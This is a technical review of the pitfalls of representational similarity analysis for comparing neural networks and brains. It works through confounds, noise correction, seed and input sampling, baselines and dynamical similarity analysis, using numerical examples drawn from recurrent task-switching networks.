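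The researchers drew 100 objects in two clusters. When the clusters were centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1), they were far apart and lay in different directions from the origin, and the two systems' tables correlated strongly by Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's measures. When the clusters were centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8), they were still far apart but lay in the same direction, and the correlation was low, although neither system had changed.

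Four objects are enough to reproduce both results. The table uses σ = 1 and objects close to the same centres.

| Objects | Kernel values within clusters | Kernel values between clusters | RDM correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 8), (2, 7), (7, 2), (8, 1) | Radial 0.37; cosine 0.99 | Radial about 0; cosine 0.25 to 0.53 | 0.96 |
| (1, 2), (2, 1), (7, 8), (8, 7) | Radial 0.37; cosine 0.80 and 0.99 | Radial about 0; cosine 0.93 to 0.97 | −0.38 |

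Dujmović and colleagues call it a mimic effect when two systems that transform their inputs differently produce similar RDMs. They call it a modulation effect when the similarity between two systems depends on the test inputs.

### A white patch and the visual cortex

The researchers chose these kernels to demonstrate the mimic effect, so they also looked for it in brain recordings. One study used responses from the inferotemporal cortex of two macaques to 3,200 images in eight categories. The researchers then added a 5-by-5-pixel white patch to each image, in a position that indicated its category. They arranged the eight positions so that the distances between them tracked the distances between categories in the monkeys' RDM.

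Image-recognition networks trained on these pictures relied entirely on the patch and performed near chance without it. Yet when the pictures included the patch, the networks' RDMs matched the monkeys' as closely as the RDMs of a network trained on ordinary images did, even though the monkeys had never seen the patches. The match was significantly weaker when the distances between patches were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the monkeys' RDM.

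A confound can produce a high score without being fitted to the neural data. Dujmović and colleagues showed this using human brain recordings and images that each contained a single pixel whose position indicated the category. They placed the pixels using only the hierarchy of categories, with animate things closer to each other than to inanimate things, and faces closer to each other than to bodies. The resulting score matched that of a network trained on natural images, whereas random positions gave a significantly lower score. Many properties of real images, such as colour and texture, could follow the same hierarchy.

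The researchers acknowledge that these experiments show that confounds can produce high scores, not that they did so in published studies. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) found some evidence of a real confound in the macaque dataset. A good proportion of the networks' success at predicting neural responses came from the image backgrounds rather than the objects. This result bears only indirectly on RSA because it concerns prediction of neural responses, not agreement between RDMs.

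### When the relevant and irrelevant features vary together

The same thing can happen when one network switches between tasks. Suppose lines vary in tilt and brightness, each on a scale from 1 to 4. In task A the network stores only the tilt, h = (tilt) u, and in task B it stores only the brightness, h = (brightness) u, where u is the direction from the eight-unit example. Whether the RDMs show this change depends on which lines the researcher presents.

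| Lines, as (tilt, brightness) | Correlation between tilt and brightness | RDM correlation across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Matched: (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| Reversed: (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2), (4, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| Partly matched: (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 4), (4, 3) | 0.8 | 0.31 |
| Balanced: (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 1), (4, 3) | 0 | −0.66 |
| All 16 combinations | 0 | −0.05 |

With the matched lines, the hidden states are identical in the two tasks, so no analysis of them could detect the switch. A decoder trained to read tilt in task A would appear to read tilt perfectly in task B. With the reversed lines, the hidden states differ but the distances between them are the same. Pattern correlation doesn't help, because it ignores the length of the hidden state. Both tasks use the direction u, so it is 1 for every set of lines in the table.

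In the balanced lines, tilt and brightness have a correlation of zero, but the distances in tilt and the distances in brightness have a correlation of −0.66. RSA compares distances, so researchers need to check the correlation between distances as well as between the features themselves. Dujmović and colleagues call it a second-order confound when two features produce similar distances.

Researchers can make this check before they record anything. They write down the RDM that each hypothesis predicts for the planned inputs, then correlate the predictions. The RDM correlation across tasks should be 1 if the network keeps storing tilt, and the value in the table if it switches to brightness. The matched lines give 1 under both hypotheses, so that experiment could not distinguish between them. Using all 16 combinations gives 1 if the network keeps storing tilt and −0.05 if it switches to brightness.

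A trial's history can also be a confound in a recurrent network. For example, if steeper lines always appear later, the hidden state could separate the lines by elapsed time in one task and by tilt in the other, yet produce much the same RDM in both. Timing and preceding inputs should therefore vary independently of the features being tested.

This is much harder with natural images or text, where researchers can't list all the features, let alone vary each one separately. Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that completely removes confounds from such data. Schütt and colleagues developed a test of whether results generalise to new inputs, which repeatedly resamples both the inputs and the subjects. It can show that a high correlation depends on a few unusual inputs, but it can't detect a confound present throughout the population the inputs came from, because every new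 sample would contain it too.

### Features that take up little of the activity

Even well-chosen inputs may not reveal a change that affects a feature accounting for little of the activity. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained feedforward networks to report two independent features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. Each feature had its own output, so the two mattered equally for the task, and the networks learned both perfectly.

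The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer's activity a linear regression could predict from each feature's value. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which restates the problem for neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%. The networks still used the hard feature. Moving the activity along that feature's direction reversed the network's answer about it for every input, without changing its answers about the easy feature.

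The gap came partly from the order of learning. Networks usually learn the easy feature first, and training them on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Networks can also compute a hard feature in several ways, each with different intermediate results, and the 5% excludes activity that represents only those results. Counting every pattern of the four relevant inputs closed the gap in networks that had learned the hard feature first, but a large gap remained in those that had learned both features together.

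The four-input example shows how this could affect an RDM correlation. Suppose the network stores features a and b in task A, with ten times as much variance along a as along b. The squared distances are then 8 along a and 0.8 along b. In task B, the network stores only one of the two features.

| Change in task B | RDM correlation if a and b have equal variance | RDM correlation if a has ten times the variance of b |
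|---|---|---|
| Feature b dropped | 0.5 | 0.996 |
| Feature a dropped | 0.5 | −0.42 |

The network has lost b entirely, even though a correlation of 0.996 suggests no change. The pattern correlation is 0.95, compared with 0.71 if the variances were equal. How much a correlation drops thus depends on how strongly the network represents the feature that changes, which may have little to do with how important that feature is to the task.

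The 2024 study also compared networks trained on different pairs of features, with five seeds for each pair, using Euclidean distances and Pearson's correlation. Networks that computed only hard features could be less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy ones, although we might expect networks that had learned the same pair to be the most alike. Cosine distance gave similar results. *What shapes feature representations?* reported that networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature closely resembled networks trained on the easy feature alone.

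When separately trained networks are compared, the cross-task value can be higher than the within-task value, which makes the correlation drop negative even though the networks compute different things. Comparing one network under two cues avoids this problem because the within-task value comes from the same network, but it can still miss a change in a weakly represented feature.

We don't know how large the bias is in recurrent networks, because the experiments did not include any. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks, though not always towards the easiest feature. Some image-recognition networks represented shape most strongly, although they learned colour first. Networks trained with one common method and moderate dropout (randomly silencing units during training) ended up slightly favouring the hard feature.

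Giving every direction of activity the same weight would not solve the problem, because it would mostly amplify irrelevant activity. Lampinen and colleagues point out that in the simple network with two outputs, all but two directions in the last hidden layer have no effect on the output. A better option is to include a separate model RDM for each feature that might matter. In the four-input example, a regression on the squared distances gives b a weight of 0.8 in task A and 0 in task B, which makes the loss of b in task B obvious. But this works only if the researcher already suspects that the network uses b.

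Behaviour can provide a clue when the researcher doesn't know what to look for. In one of the 2024 networks, keeping only the two largest principal components left accuracy perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one, which needed at least four components. If a network can do something that its strongest activity can't explain, the RDM probably omits something too.

### Scores that depend on a few units

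A high score can also hide changes in how the units divide up the computation. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, compares networks in two ways. The first uses RSA and CKA to measure the similarity of their responses to different inputs. The second treats units as similar if they respond alike across inputs, then tests whether the two networks have similar arrangements of units. It uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which is based on the matching between two sets of points that best preserves the distances within each set.

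The researchers trained 20 ordinary convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits, and another 20 with a penalty that pushed each hidden unit to specialise in one digit. Both groups were about 98.5% accurate. The table gives each group's average similarity to the ordinary networks.

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Specialised networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
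| Arrangement of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

RSA and CKA detected no significant difference, although the specialised networks used more separate pathways for different digits. The specialised networks were also slightly worse at recognising heavily blurred images, averaging 28% accuracy compared with 32%, but the difference was not significant at any single level of heavy blur. The penalty changed both the connections and the sharpness of the units' responses, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. With a penalty five times as strong, the RSA score fell to 0.90, so RSA was not completely insensitive.

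Bertram and colleagues also tested how many neurons a high score requires, using recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex. A well-chosen 5% of the neurons nearly reproduced the scores of the full population on all their measures. For RSA and CKA, even a random 5% came close, though a deliberately poor choice of neurons scored much lower.

A random sample of neurons can be enough to approximate the whole population's RDM because neurons often carry overlapping information. This redundancy helps neuroscientists, who can usually record only a small sample, but it limits what they can infer about the rest of the population from a high RDM correlation. If a new cue silenced a random 95% of the units in a redundant network and left the others unchanged, the distances between hidden states would shrink but keep nearly the same proportions, so the RDM correlation would stay close to 1.

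The change would lower the pattern correlation to about √0.05, or 0.22, if activity is spread evenly across the units and has a mean of zero. Comparing the variance of each unit's responses in the two tasks would also reveal the change.

### What a high correlation can support

Neither critique recommends abandoning RSA. Dujmović and colleagues object to inferring a shared mechanism from a high score, particularly when both systems are complex and the inputs are natural images. They consider RSA useful for comparing a measured RDM with RDMs that express clear hypotheses. They also recommend testing a wider range of inputs, including some for which competing hypotheses predict different results.

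Researchers need to test several hypotheses because a wrong one can fit quite well. Suppose the network stores the tilt and brightness of the 16 lines above equally, in perpendicular directions. Its RDM would have a correlation of 0.69 with the RDM for tilt alone. A researcher who tested only the tilt model might conclude that the network mainly stores tilt. A brightness model would also have a correlation of 0.69, and a model that combined the two would fit perfectly.

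Researchers can also test whether their analysis can distinguish the hypotheses. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) describes the standard test, called model recovery. Researchers simulate data from each model in turn, analyse it as if it were real, and count how often the analysis identifies the model that produced it. In the paper's test on behavioural data, accuracy stayed below 80% even with millions of simulated trials. For a task-switching network, the simulated data could be hidden states that keep both features, drop one or swap them, with realistic noise and variances. If the analysis can't distinguish these cases, a high correlation in the real network is weak evidence for any of them.

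A high correlation is informative when the inputs and the analysis pass such tests. Schütt and colleagues explain that the full set of distances captures the information available to any linear projection, provided the noise is equal in all directions. If the distances and the noise are the same in two tasks, a linear readout can make the same distinctions between the tested inputs in both, though it may need different weights. But even a correlation of 1 doesn't guarantee equal distances, and the earlier correlation was 0.996 despite the loss of a whole feature.

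Two networks can have the same distances between their hidden states even if they produce those states differently or use different distinctions among them. Even identical trajectories can have different causes. Grujičić's *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* similarly argues that RSA does not provide enough evidence that an image-recognition network works by the same mechanism as the brain.

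A philosopher who rejects Fodor and Lepore's objection could hold that a representation gets its content only from its relations to other representations. On that view, a high correlation could support a stronger conclusion about representation, though not about mechanism. Dujmović and colleagues reply that even then the similarity can depend on the inputs, as it did for the two kernels. They recommend describing a high score as a similarity of representational geometries. For the network that switches tasks, one could accurately report that the hidden states for these 16 lines had nearly the same relative distances under both cues.

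## Which controls does a reported drop need?

If the RDM correlation between the memory task and the category task is 0.60, the drop from 1 could reflect a change in how the network represents the lines. It could also come from measurement noise, an unusual network or set of inputs, the cue acting as an extra input, or a difference in accuracy or timing. Similarity among the inputs can instead raise the correlation and hide a real change.

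### Measurement noise

Noise lowers a cross-task correlation even if the stimulus geometry is identical in both tasks, so researchers who ignore it may mistake noise for an effect of the task. The standard correction is

r_corrected = r_AB / √(r_AA r_BB)

where r_AB is the cross-task correlation, and r_AA and r_BB are the within-task reliabilities. If the cross-task correlation is 0.60 and the reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.70, the corrected value is 0.60/0.75, or about 0.80. Noise therefore accounted for about half of the gap between 0.60 and 1.

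The formula treats each measured value as a true value plus independent noise. On average, this noise doesn't change the covariance between the two tasks, but it increases the variance within each. Reliability is the share of the variance that comes from the true values, so the measured correlation is the true one multiplied by √(r_AA r_BB).

All three correlations must use the same amount of data. Researchers often estimate reliability by correlating one half of the trials with the other, and each half is noisier than the full set. If the 0.80 and 0.70 came from halves but the 0.60 came from all the trials, the correction would be too large. For pattern correlations, the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), estimates the full-data reliabilities as 0.89 and 0.82, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.70.

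The correction is unsafe if the two tasks share noise. *Representational structure or task structure?* (Cai, Schuck and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier brain-imaging work in which RDMs from different regions were very similar if they came from the same trials, but not if they came from separate trials. The regions shared spontaneous fluctuations unrelated to the stimuli. The same problem arises in an artificial network if a researcher uses the same random numbers for the internal noise under both cues. The shared noise raises r_AB, and the correction then raises it further.

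The correction can also be too small. Unequal noise biases ordinary distances the same way in both halves of the data, so the RDM looks reliable even though it is wrong. Cross-validated distances avoid this bias.

Very low reliabilities also make the corrected correlation unstable. Correcting a correlation of 0.15 with reliabilities of 0.10 and 0.12 gives 1.37, which is impossible for a true correlation. In such cases, collecting more trials is better than applying the correction.

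If there are several noisy RDMs, such as one per person, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* recommends estimating a noise ceiling, the highest average correlation any model could be expected to reach. Correlating each person's RDM with the average over everyone gives an upper bound, and leaving that person out of the average gives a lower bound. In *Human EEG and Recurrent Neural Networks Exhibit Common Temporal Dynamics*, Hashemnia, Grasse and colleagues (2021) compared a speech-recognition network with EEG recordings from 15 people. Their noise ceiling was between 0.094 and 0.295, so a correlation of 0.1 could have been close to the best possible.

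A noise-free network has a reliability of 1, so its RDM correlations need no correction for noise. Any drop in correlation, even to 0.999, reflects a real difference for that network and those inputs, but the difference may be trivial. Repeating the trials would only reproduce it. To find out whether it matters, researchers need to test other networks and inputs and compare the drop with a baseline.

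### How many networks?

A drop in one network may be specific to its random seed. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) measured how much RDMs vary between seeds in image-recognition networks without recurrence. They trained ten networks that differed only in their initial weights and computed RDMs for 1,000 images. All the networks had accuracies between 84.4% and 85.9%, but in the final layer, the RDMs of two networks shared only 44% of their variance on average, a correlation of about 0.67. Training networks on separate sets of images from the same categories produced differences of a similar size.

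The average positions of the ten categories were much more consistent across networks, with 88% shared variance. The networks differed mainly in how they arranged the images within each category, which the training objective hardly constrained. Using Euclidean distance instead of correlation distance raised the 44% to 74%. Mehrer and colleagues concluded that researchers should treat networks like participants in an experiment and study groups of them.

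*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found qualitatively different solutions among networks with identical training settings. Averaging the drop across seeds can hide such differences. If half the networks have a drop of 0.4 and the rest have none, the average of 0.2 matches none of them, so it is worth plotting the drop for each seed.

Some features are more consistent across training runs than others. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks learned several internal structures for the same task, but the units that produced one of the rhythms remained relatively independent of the others in most runs. Huang and colleagues trained 50 seeds per task and found that lengthening the delay in a comparison task made the networks' dynamics more alike, so the number of seeds a study needs may depend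 on the task. They also compared samples of activity from the same network, which shows how large a difference to expect when the network has not changed.

In a network that switches tasks, each seed gives one independent value of the drop. With five seeds, a two-sided sign test can't produce a p-value below 2/32, or about 0.06, even if every network changes in the same direction. With ten seeds, the minimum is 0.002. But testing whether the drop is greater than zero is pointless in noise-free networks. Their within-task correlation is 1, so the drop can't be negative, and any change makes it positive.

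Pairs of networks require more care because they are not independent. Ten networks form 45 pairs, but each network belongs to nine of them, so one unusual network can affect nine correlations. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) estimated its uncertainty by leaving out one network at a time, along with all its pairs. To compare training objectives, it used permutation tests that kept networks with the same seed matched.

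### How many inputs?

Training more networks doesn't show whether a result would hold for new inputs. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared image-recognition networks with human brain recordings, using five seeds for each learning rule. In a late visual region, the standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.002. The choice of images created much more uncertainty. The interval for the difference between untrained networks and those trained by backpropagation ran from −0.014 to 0.004, so more seeds would have done little to settle which matched the recordings better.

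Ignoring the uncertainty that comes from the choice of inputs can produce many false positives. Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that were equally good on a large pool of inputs, then tested them on a small sample from the pool. With 40 subjects, tests that considered only variation between subjects wrongly found a difference in up to 60% of cases. The error rate grew with the number of subjects, because adding subjects made the estimated difference more precise for that one unrepresentative sample. Researchers can easily run into the same problem with artificial networks, because it is easy to train many seeds and test them all on the same inputs.

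Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, examined a dataset in which each of ten people saw 72 images 72 times. Many studies had trained decoders on some trials and tested them on other trials with the same images. This overestimated the decoders' accuracy by 4.46% to 7.42%, and made it possible to decode invented categories that did not meaningfully differ. For a network with internal noise, a decoder's training and test sets should therefore contain different inputs, not just different trials of the same inputs.

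The entries of an RDM aren't independent because each input contributes to many of them. Twenty inputs give 190 distances, and a significance test that treated these as 190 separate observations would greatly overstate the certainty of the result. The bootstrap instead resamples the inputs with replacement, rebuilds the RDMs and recomputes the correlation many times. Schütt and colleagues exclude the distances between copies of the same input, which would otherwise add zeros to the resampled RDMs.

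To generalise to new networks and new inputs together, researchers can resample both. But the simple version of this method counts the measurement noise three times. If V_seeds and V_inputs are the variances from resampling only seeds or only inputs, and V_both is the variance from resampling both, the corrected estimate is

V = 2(V_seeds + V_inputs) − V_both

Suppose the true variances are 1 for seeds, 4 for inputs and 2 for noise. Resampling only seeds gives a variance of 1 + 2 = 3, and resampling only inputs gives 4 + 2 = 6. Resampling both gives 1 + 4 + 3 × 2 = 11. The corrected variance is 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7, which matches the true total of 1 + 4 + 2. Schütt and colleagues found in simulations that the method was accurate with at least 20 subjects and 40 inputs.

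Some experiments don't need to generalise to new inputs. Schütt and colleagues give the example of a study of finger movements that included all five fingers. Similarly, the inputs ++, +−, −+ and −− are every possible combination of two binary features.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test checks whether two RDMs are related. The researcher shuffles the input labels in one RDM and recalculates the correlation for each ordering. The p-value is the proportion of orderings that give a correlation at least as high as the original. Four inputs have only 4! = 24 orderings, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04.

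Symmetry can make the test even weaker. In the eight-unit example, the four states in task A form a square, so eight of the 24 orderings leave its RDM unchanged. A perfect match between two such RDMs therefore has a p-value of 8/24, or 0.33. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* recommends at least seven inputs (5,040 orderings), and its software requires 20.

A test whose null hypothesis is that two RDMs are unrelated doesn't show whether their correlation has dropped. A low p-value is evidence that the RDMs have something in common, but a high one isn't evidence that the task changed them, because there may be too few inputs to detect a relationship.

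To test for a drop in a noisy network, a researcher can shuffle the task labels of the trials. For each input, the researcher pools the trials from both tasks and divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes, then recomputes the cross-task correlation once all inputs have been shuffled. If the task makes no difference, the original correlation should be similar to the shuffled ones. The researcher should first subtract each task's mean pattern, because a constant task signal would otherwise distort the shuffled RDMs. A difference in noise between the tasks can also affect the result.

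### Untrained networks and meaningless cues

A cue can change the stimulus geometry before any training. Suppose that under one cue, one tanh unit receives a total input of +1 or −1 depending on feature a, and another receives +1 or −1 depending on feature b. Each unit's activation differs by 1.52 between the two values of its feature. Under a second cue, the random initial weights from the cue add 3 to the second unit's total input. Its activations become tanh(4) and tanh(2), which differ by 0.04. The RDM correlation between the two cues is about 0.5, as it would be if the network had learned to ignore feature b under the second cue.

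Comparison with an untrained network given the same cue therefore keeps researchers from attributing such a drop to learning. The untrained network should have the trained network's architecture and initial weights, because the effect depends on the size of those weights. In the 128-unit networks of Huang and colleagues, the initial weights were between −0.09 and 0.09, so a cue input of 1 could hardly saturate a unit in a single step.

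The untrained baseline needs several seeds too. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) repeated its comparison of image networks and brains using different random initialisations of the networks. The untrained scores varied more in some architectures than in others, but generally by less than the gap between trained and untrained networks.

Hashemnia and colleagues used 100 untrained networks to check whether their speech network's dynamics came only from the sound. Only the recurrent layer's RDM matched the brain recordings significantly better than the untrained networks did (p = 0.011). The next layer was close to the threshold (p = 0.07). The comparison treated the 15 people as the sample and included only one trained network, so it doesn't show that other networks trained on speech would behave the same way.

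A trained network's hidden states can also change with the cue even when the task stays the same. To measure this, researchers can train the network with two cues for the memory task that appear equally often and require the same responses. If the RDM correlation is 0.75 between these duplicate cues and 0.70 between the memory and category cues, most of the drop would occur even without a change of task. Comparing the two drops within each seed also avoids the pointless test of whether a drop differs from zero.

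Another possible baseline is a cue input with untrained weights. Because its effect is random, this cue may push the network into states that never occurred during training. The researcher should check that the network still performs the task, and that the untrained cue shifts the network's total inputs by about as much as the real cue does.

For separately trained networks, the natural baseline is a second seed trained on the same task. This baseline is less useful for a single network that switches tasks, because a small drop in similarity within that network could be important even if two seeds differ by more.

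### Separating the inputs from the training

Fakharian, Ghalambor and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effect of Input and Task-optimization on the Dynamics of RNNs*, tried to separate the effects of the inputs from those of training. They trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs on four tasks, with five seeds for each architecture. The tasks were context-dependent decision-making, responding or withholding a response, comparing two stimuli across a delay, and combining uncertain evidence. Each network learned one task, and all tasks had the same sequence of phases.

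The researchers first gave trained and untrained networks the same task inputs. If the dynamics for two tasks differ as much in untrained networks as in trained ones, training isn't needed to explain the difference. The researchers then gave the trained networks either their normal inputs or random noise with the same number of dimensions. Differences that persist with noise must come from the networks rather than the structure of the inputs.

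One study compared the networks with DSA in each phase, reduced the results to two dimensions, and measured how well a linear classifier could separate the tasks. Separability varied considerably with the architecture and the pair of tasks. An analysis combining all the comparisons suggested that input structure was the main influence on task-specific dynamics.

An earlier abstract, Ghalambor's (2024) *Identifying task-specific dynamics in recurrent neural networks using Dynamical Similarity Analysis*, also reported large effects of the inputs. In that study, most pairs of tasks had linearly separable dynamics before training. Training made some pairs easier to separate and others harder. When tasks shared components, the separation depended largely on the initial weights.

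These results give good reason to doubt that a difference between networks trained on separate tasks reflects what they learned. But they concern dynamics rather than RDMs, and the 2025 study covers only four tasks. They are also less worrying for a network that receives identical stimuli under two cues, because only the cue input differs. Duplicate cues and an untrained network can test for the cue's effect.

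### Accuracy, output and timing

A network that is 99% accurate in one task and 70% accurate in the other may have a low cross-task correlation because it has only partly learned the second task. Training until both tasks reach the same accuracy reduces this problem. Si and Qin found that hidden states can drift even when performance is stable, so the recordings should also come from the same stage of training.

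Two networks can be equally accurate but give different outputs. If both are 90% accurate on 100 inputs, they may get the same 10 wrong, or their mistakes may fall on 20 different inputs. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) describes how the ReSi benchmark tests similarity measures against differences in accuracy and in predictions. One test measures whether less similar networks differ more in accuracy, and another compares their predictions input by input.

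In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared 50 image-recognition networks with a reference network and found only a weak relation between similarity and accuracy. The rank correlation between dissimilarity, measured with CKA, and the difference in accuracy was 0.16, partly because the networks had almost the same accuracy (standard deviation 0.3%). Matching accuracy therefore rules out only one explanation for a drop.

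Researchers can limit the comparison to inputs that the network responds to correctly in both tasks. They need to check that the remaining inputs are still balanced. If most errors involve lines near the category boundary, excluding those lines also removes the shortest distances between categories.

The required response can also affect the hidden state. If the response can be determined before the delay ends, the network may start preparing its output during the delay, and a researcher could mistake this preparation for a change in how the network stores the line. Showing the response options only after the delay prevents the network from preparing a particular response before then. Timing should also match across conditions. If the cue comes after the stimulus, the time steps before the cue provide a direct check, because the conditions should not yet differ.

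### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Inputs that are physically alike tend to evoke similar activity in almost any network. Two RDMs can therefore correlate strongly even if the networks have little else in common, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the task made no difference. Cui and colleagues demonstrated this with two image networks whose weights they had disrupted with random noise. The CKA score between their first layers was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a version of it trained further on similar images.

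Their correction subtracts the part of each RDM that the input RDM can predict. Let d be the squared Euclidean distances between the hidden states, and d⁰ those between the inputs. The corrected values are

d − αd⁰, where α = Σ d⁰d / Σ (d⁰)²

The deconfounded RSA score is the Spearman correlation between the corrected values for the two networks. Applying the same kind of correction to CKA reduced the score for the disrupted networks to 0.43, compared with 0.72 for the related networks.

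Cui and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish networks trained on two image collections from randomised networks. In the second block of layers, ordinary RSA identified none or 28% of the trained pairs, depending on the randomisation method. Deconfounded RSA identified all of them, but at most 8% by the third block, so the correction worked mainly in early layers. The correction assumes that the input RDM adds linearly to the hidden RDM, which may be less true deeper in the network.

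The correction can also exaggerate a small change. In the four-input example, the input RDM is 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1. Suppose task A shortens feature b to 71% of its original length and task B does the same to feature a. The squared distances are then 4, 8, 12, 12, 8, 4 in task A and 8, 4, 12, 12, 4, 8 in task B, and their correlation is 0.5. Because α is 6 for both tasks, the correction leaves −2, 2, 0, 0, 2, −2 in task A and 2, −2, 0, 0, −2, 2 in task B. The corrected correlation is therefore −1.

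The corrected correlation of −1 correctly shows that the tasks compress different features. But if each task shortened its feature by only 1%, the ordinary correlation would be 0.999 and the corrected one would still be −1. If neither task changed the features at all, the corrected values would all be zero and their correlation would be undefined. It is therefore best to report both correlations and the size of the values that remain after the correction, since small values in a noisy network may be mostly noise.

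A recurrent network's hidden state also depends on earlier inputs, so the input RDM should cover the whole sequence up to the step being compared. Controlling for the hidden-state RDM from the previous time step instead would remove whatever the network was already storing. Cui and colleagues raise a similar objection to controlling for the previous layer in an image network.

### Similarity from neighbouring time points

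Events can also appear similar because they occur close together in time. Cai and colleagues applied RSA to brain recordings from a task with 16 states, some of which often came just before certain others. RSA arranged the states in a pattern that matched the structure of the task. When the researchers applied the same analysis to random noise, which contained no information about the task, the results reproduced 84% of the variance in the original similarity values.

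The problem arose in estimating the activity for each event. Brain-imaging responses last several seconds and overlap, so researchers use regression to separate them. If X describes the expected time course of each event and ε is the noise, the estimated patterns equal the true patterns plus (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε. Even if the noise is independent over time with variance σ², the errors have covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, so the errors for overlapping events are correlated in a way that depends on the timing of the task.

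Researchers can record an artificial network's hidden states directly, so they don't need this regression. But each state still depends on the ones before it. In a simple noisy network where each unit keeps 90% of its activity from one step to the next, the expected correlation is 0.9 between states one step apart and 0.35 between states ten steps apart. If a researcher presents the inputs in one continuous sequence, neighbouring inputs will seem similar whatever the network encodes. This can hide a drop if both tasks use the same order, or create a spurious one if the orders differ.

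Resetting the hidden state before each trial removes carry-over from earlier trials. If the experiment requires a continuous sequence, the researcher can randomise the order of the inputs in each run and compute distances only between states from different runs. The researcher can also replace the stimuli with random numbers while keeping the cues and timing the same. Any similarity that then remains between the two tasks' RDMs can't come from the stimuli.

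## What do analyses of dynamics and interventions add?

RSA compares the positions of hidden states. But a recurrent network computes by moving from one state to the next, and different rules of movement can produce the same positions. Analyses of dynamics estimate these rules and compare them across tasks. Interventions change a network's states or connections to test whether a difference found between tasks affects what the network does.

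### The same positions under different rules

Suppose a network with one unit adds up its inputs by the rule

h_t = λh_(t−1) + x_t

A network with λ = 1 keeps its whole running total, while one with λ = 0.5 loses half of the total at every step. Starting from zero, inputs of 1, 1, 1 and 1 take the first network through the states 1, 2, 3 and 4. Inputs of 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 take the second network through the same states, so no measure of position can distinguish the two. But if we raise each network's first state by 0.4, the first network is still 0.4 too high at step 4, while the second is only 0.05 too high.

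A cue could cause a similar change within one tanh network by pushing units towards the flat part of the tanh curve. This would weaken the effect of the connections between them, as a lower λ does. If the cue also changed the units' response to the stimulus, the two effects could partly cancel in the recorded states.

Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues proposed DSA in *Beyond Geometry* (2023) partly because of the opposite error, in which networks with equivalent dynamics look different. Chen, Vedovati and colleagues point out in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) that RSA assumes independent samples, although each state of a recurrent network depends on the one before. They add that RSA can still reveal differences in dynamics if researchers compare trajectories aligned in time.

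### How DSA compares the rules

DSA estimates a linear rule for each system and then measures how far apart the rules are. It starts with delay embedding, which joins each recorded state to several earlier ones:

(x_t, x_(t−τ), x_(t−2τ), …, x_(t−pτ))

Here τ is the interval between the recorded states and p is the number of delays. The earlier states help because a single measurement may be ambiguous. For example, suppose we record only one coordinate of a state that moves around a circle by 30 degrees per step, so that x_t = cos(30°t). The value 0.5 occurs once on the way up and once on the way down. Two successive values show which it is, and they also predict the next one exactly:

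x_(t+1) = 1.73x_t − x_(t−1)

This rule is linear, although a network's own update rule usually isn't. Koopman theory justifies this by representing a nonlinear system through functions of its state that evolve linearly over time. An exact description may require infinitely many of these functions, so a finite set of delayed measurements serves as an approximation.

The researcher next reduces each system's embedded data to r coordinates, rescales them to equal variance, and uses regression to find the r-by-r matrix A that best predicts each point from the one before. This gives one matrix for each system, A₁ and A₂.

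The entries of A₁ and A₂ depend on the choice of axes, so DSA looks for the rotation or reflection C that makes the matrices most alike. If x = Cy and y follows y_(t+1) = A₂y_t, then

x_(t+1) = Cy_(t+1) = CA₂y_t = CA₂C⁻¹x_t

The distance is therefore

d = min over C of ‖A₁ − CA₂C⁻¹‖

Another version of DSA measures the angle between the two matrices, from 0 to π. Suppose the hidden state moves around the circle by 30 degrees per step in task A and 60 degrees in task B. The RDM correlation is still 1 at every step because the states for all inputs rotate together, but the angular DSA distance is 30 degrees, or 0.52 radians.

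Because C can be any rotation, DSA gives the same result whether two tasks use the same units or entirely different ones. It is therefore best to report pattern correlation as well for a network that switches tasks.

Ostrow and colleagues compared DSA with Procrustes analysis, which rotates one set of states onto another and measures the remaining distance. They trained 240 networks, with four architectures and two activation functions, to remember three binary values. Earlier work had found equivalent fixed points across architectures for this task. Procrustes distances grouped the networks by architecture, while nearly all the DSA distances were close to zero.

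They also compared three noisy systems that make decisions differently. One settles at either of two stable states, one holds a total along a line of fixed points, and one gradually loses that total. They chose the inputs so that the average trajectories were indistinguishable. A classifier using DSA distances still identified the type of system almost perfectly, because the noise on individual trials revealed how each system responded to small disturbances. If a network has no noise, researchers could observe these responses by starting it from many slightly different states.

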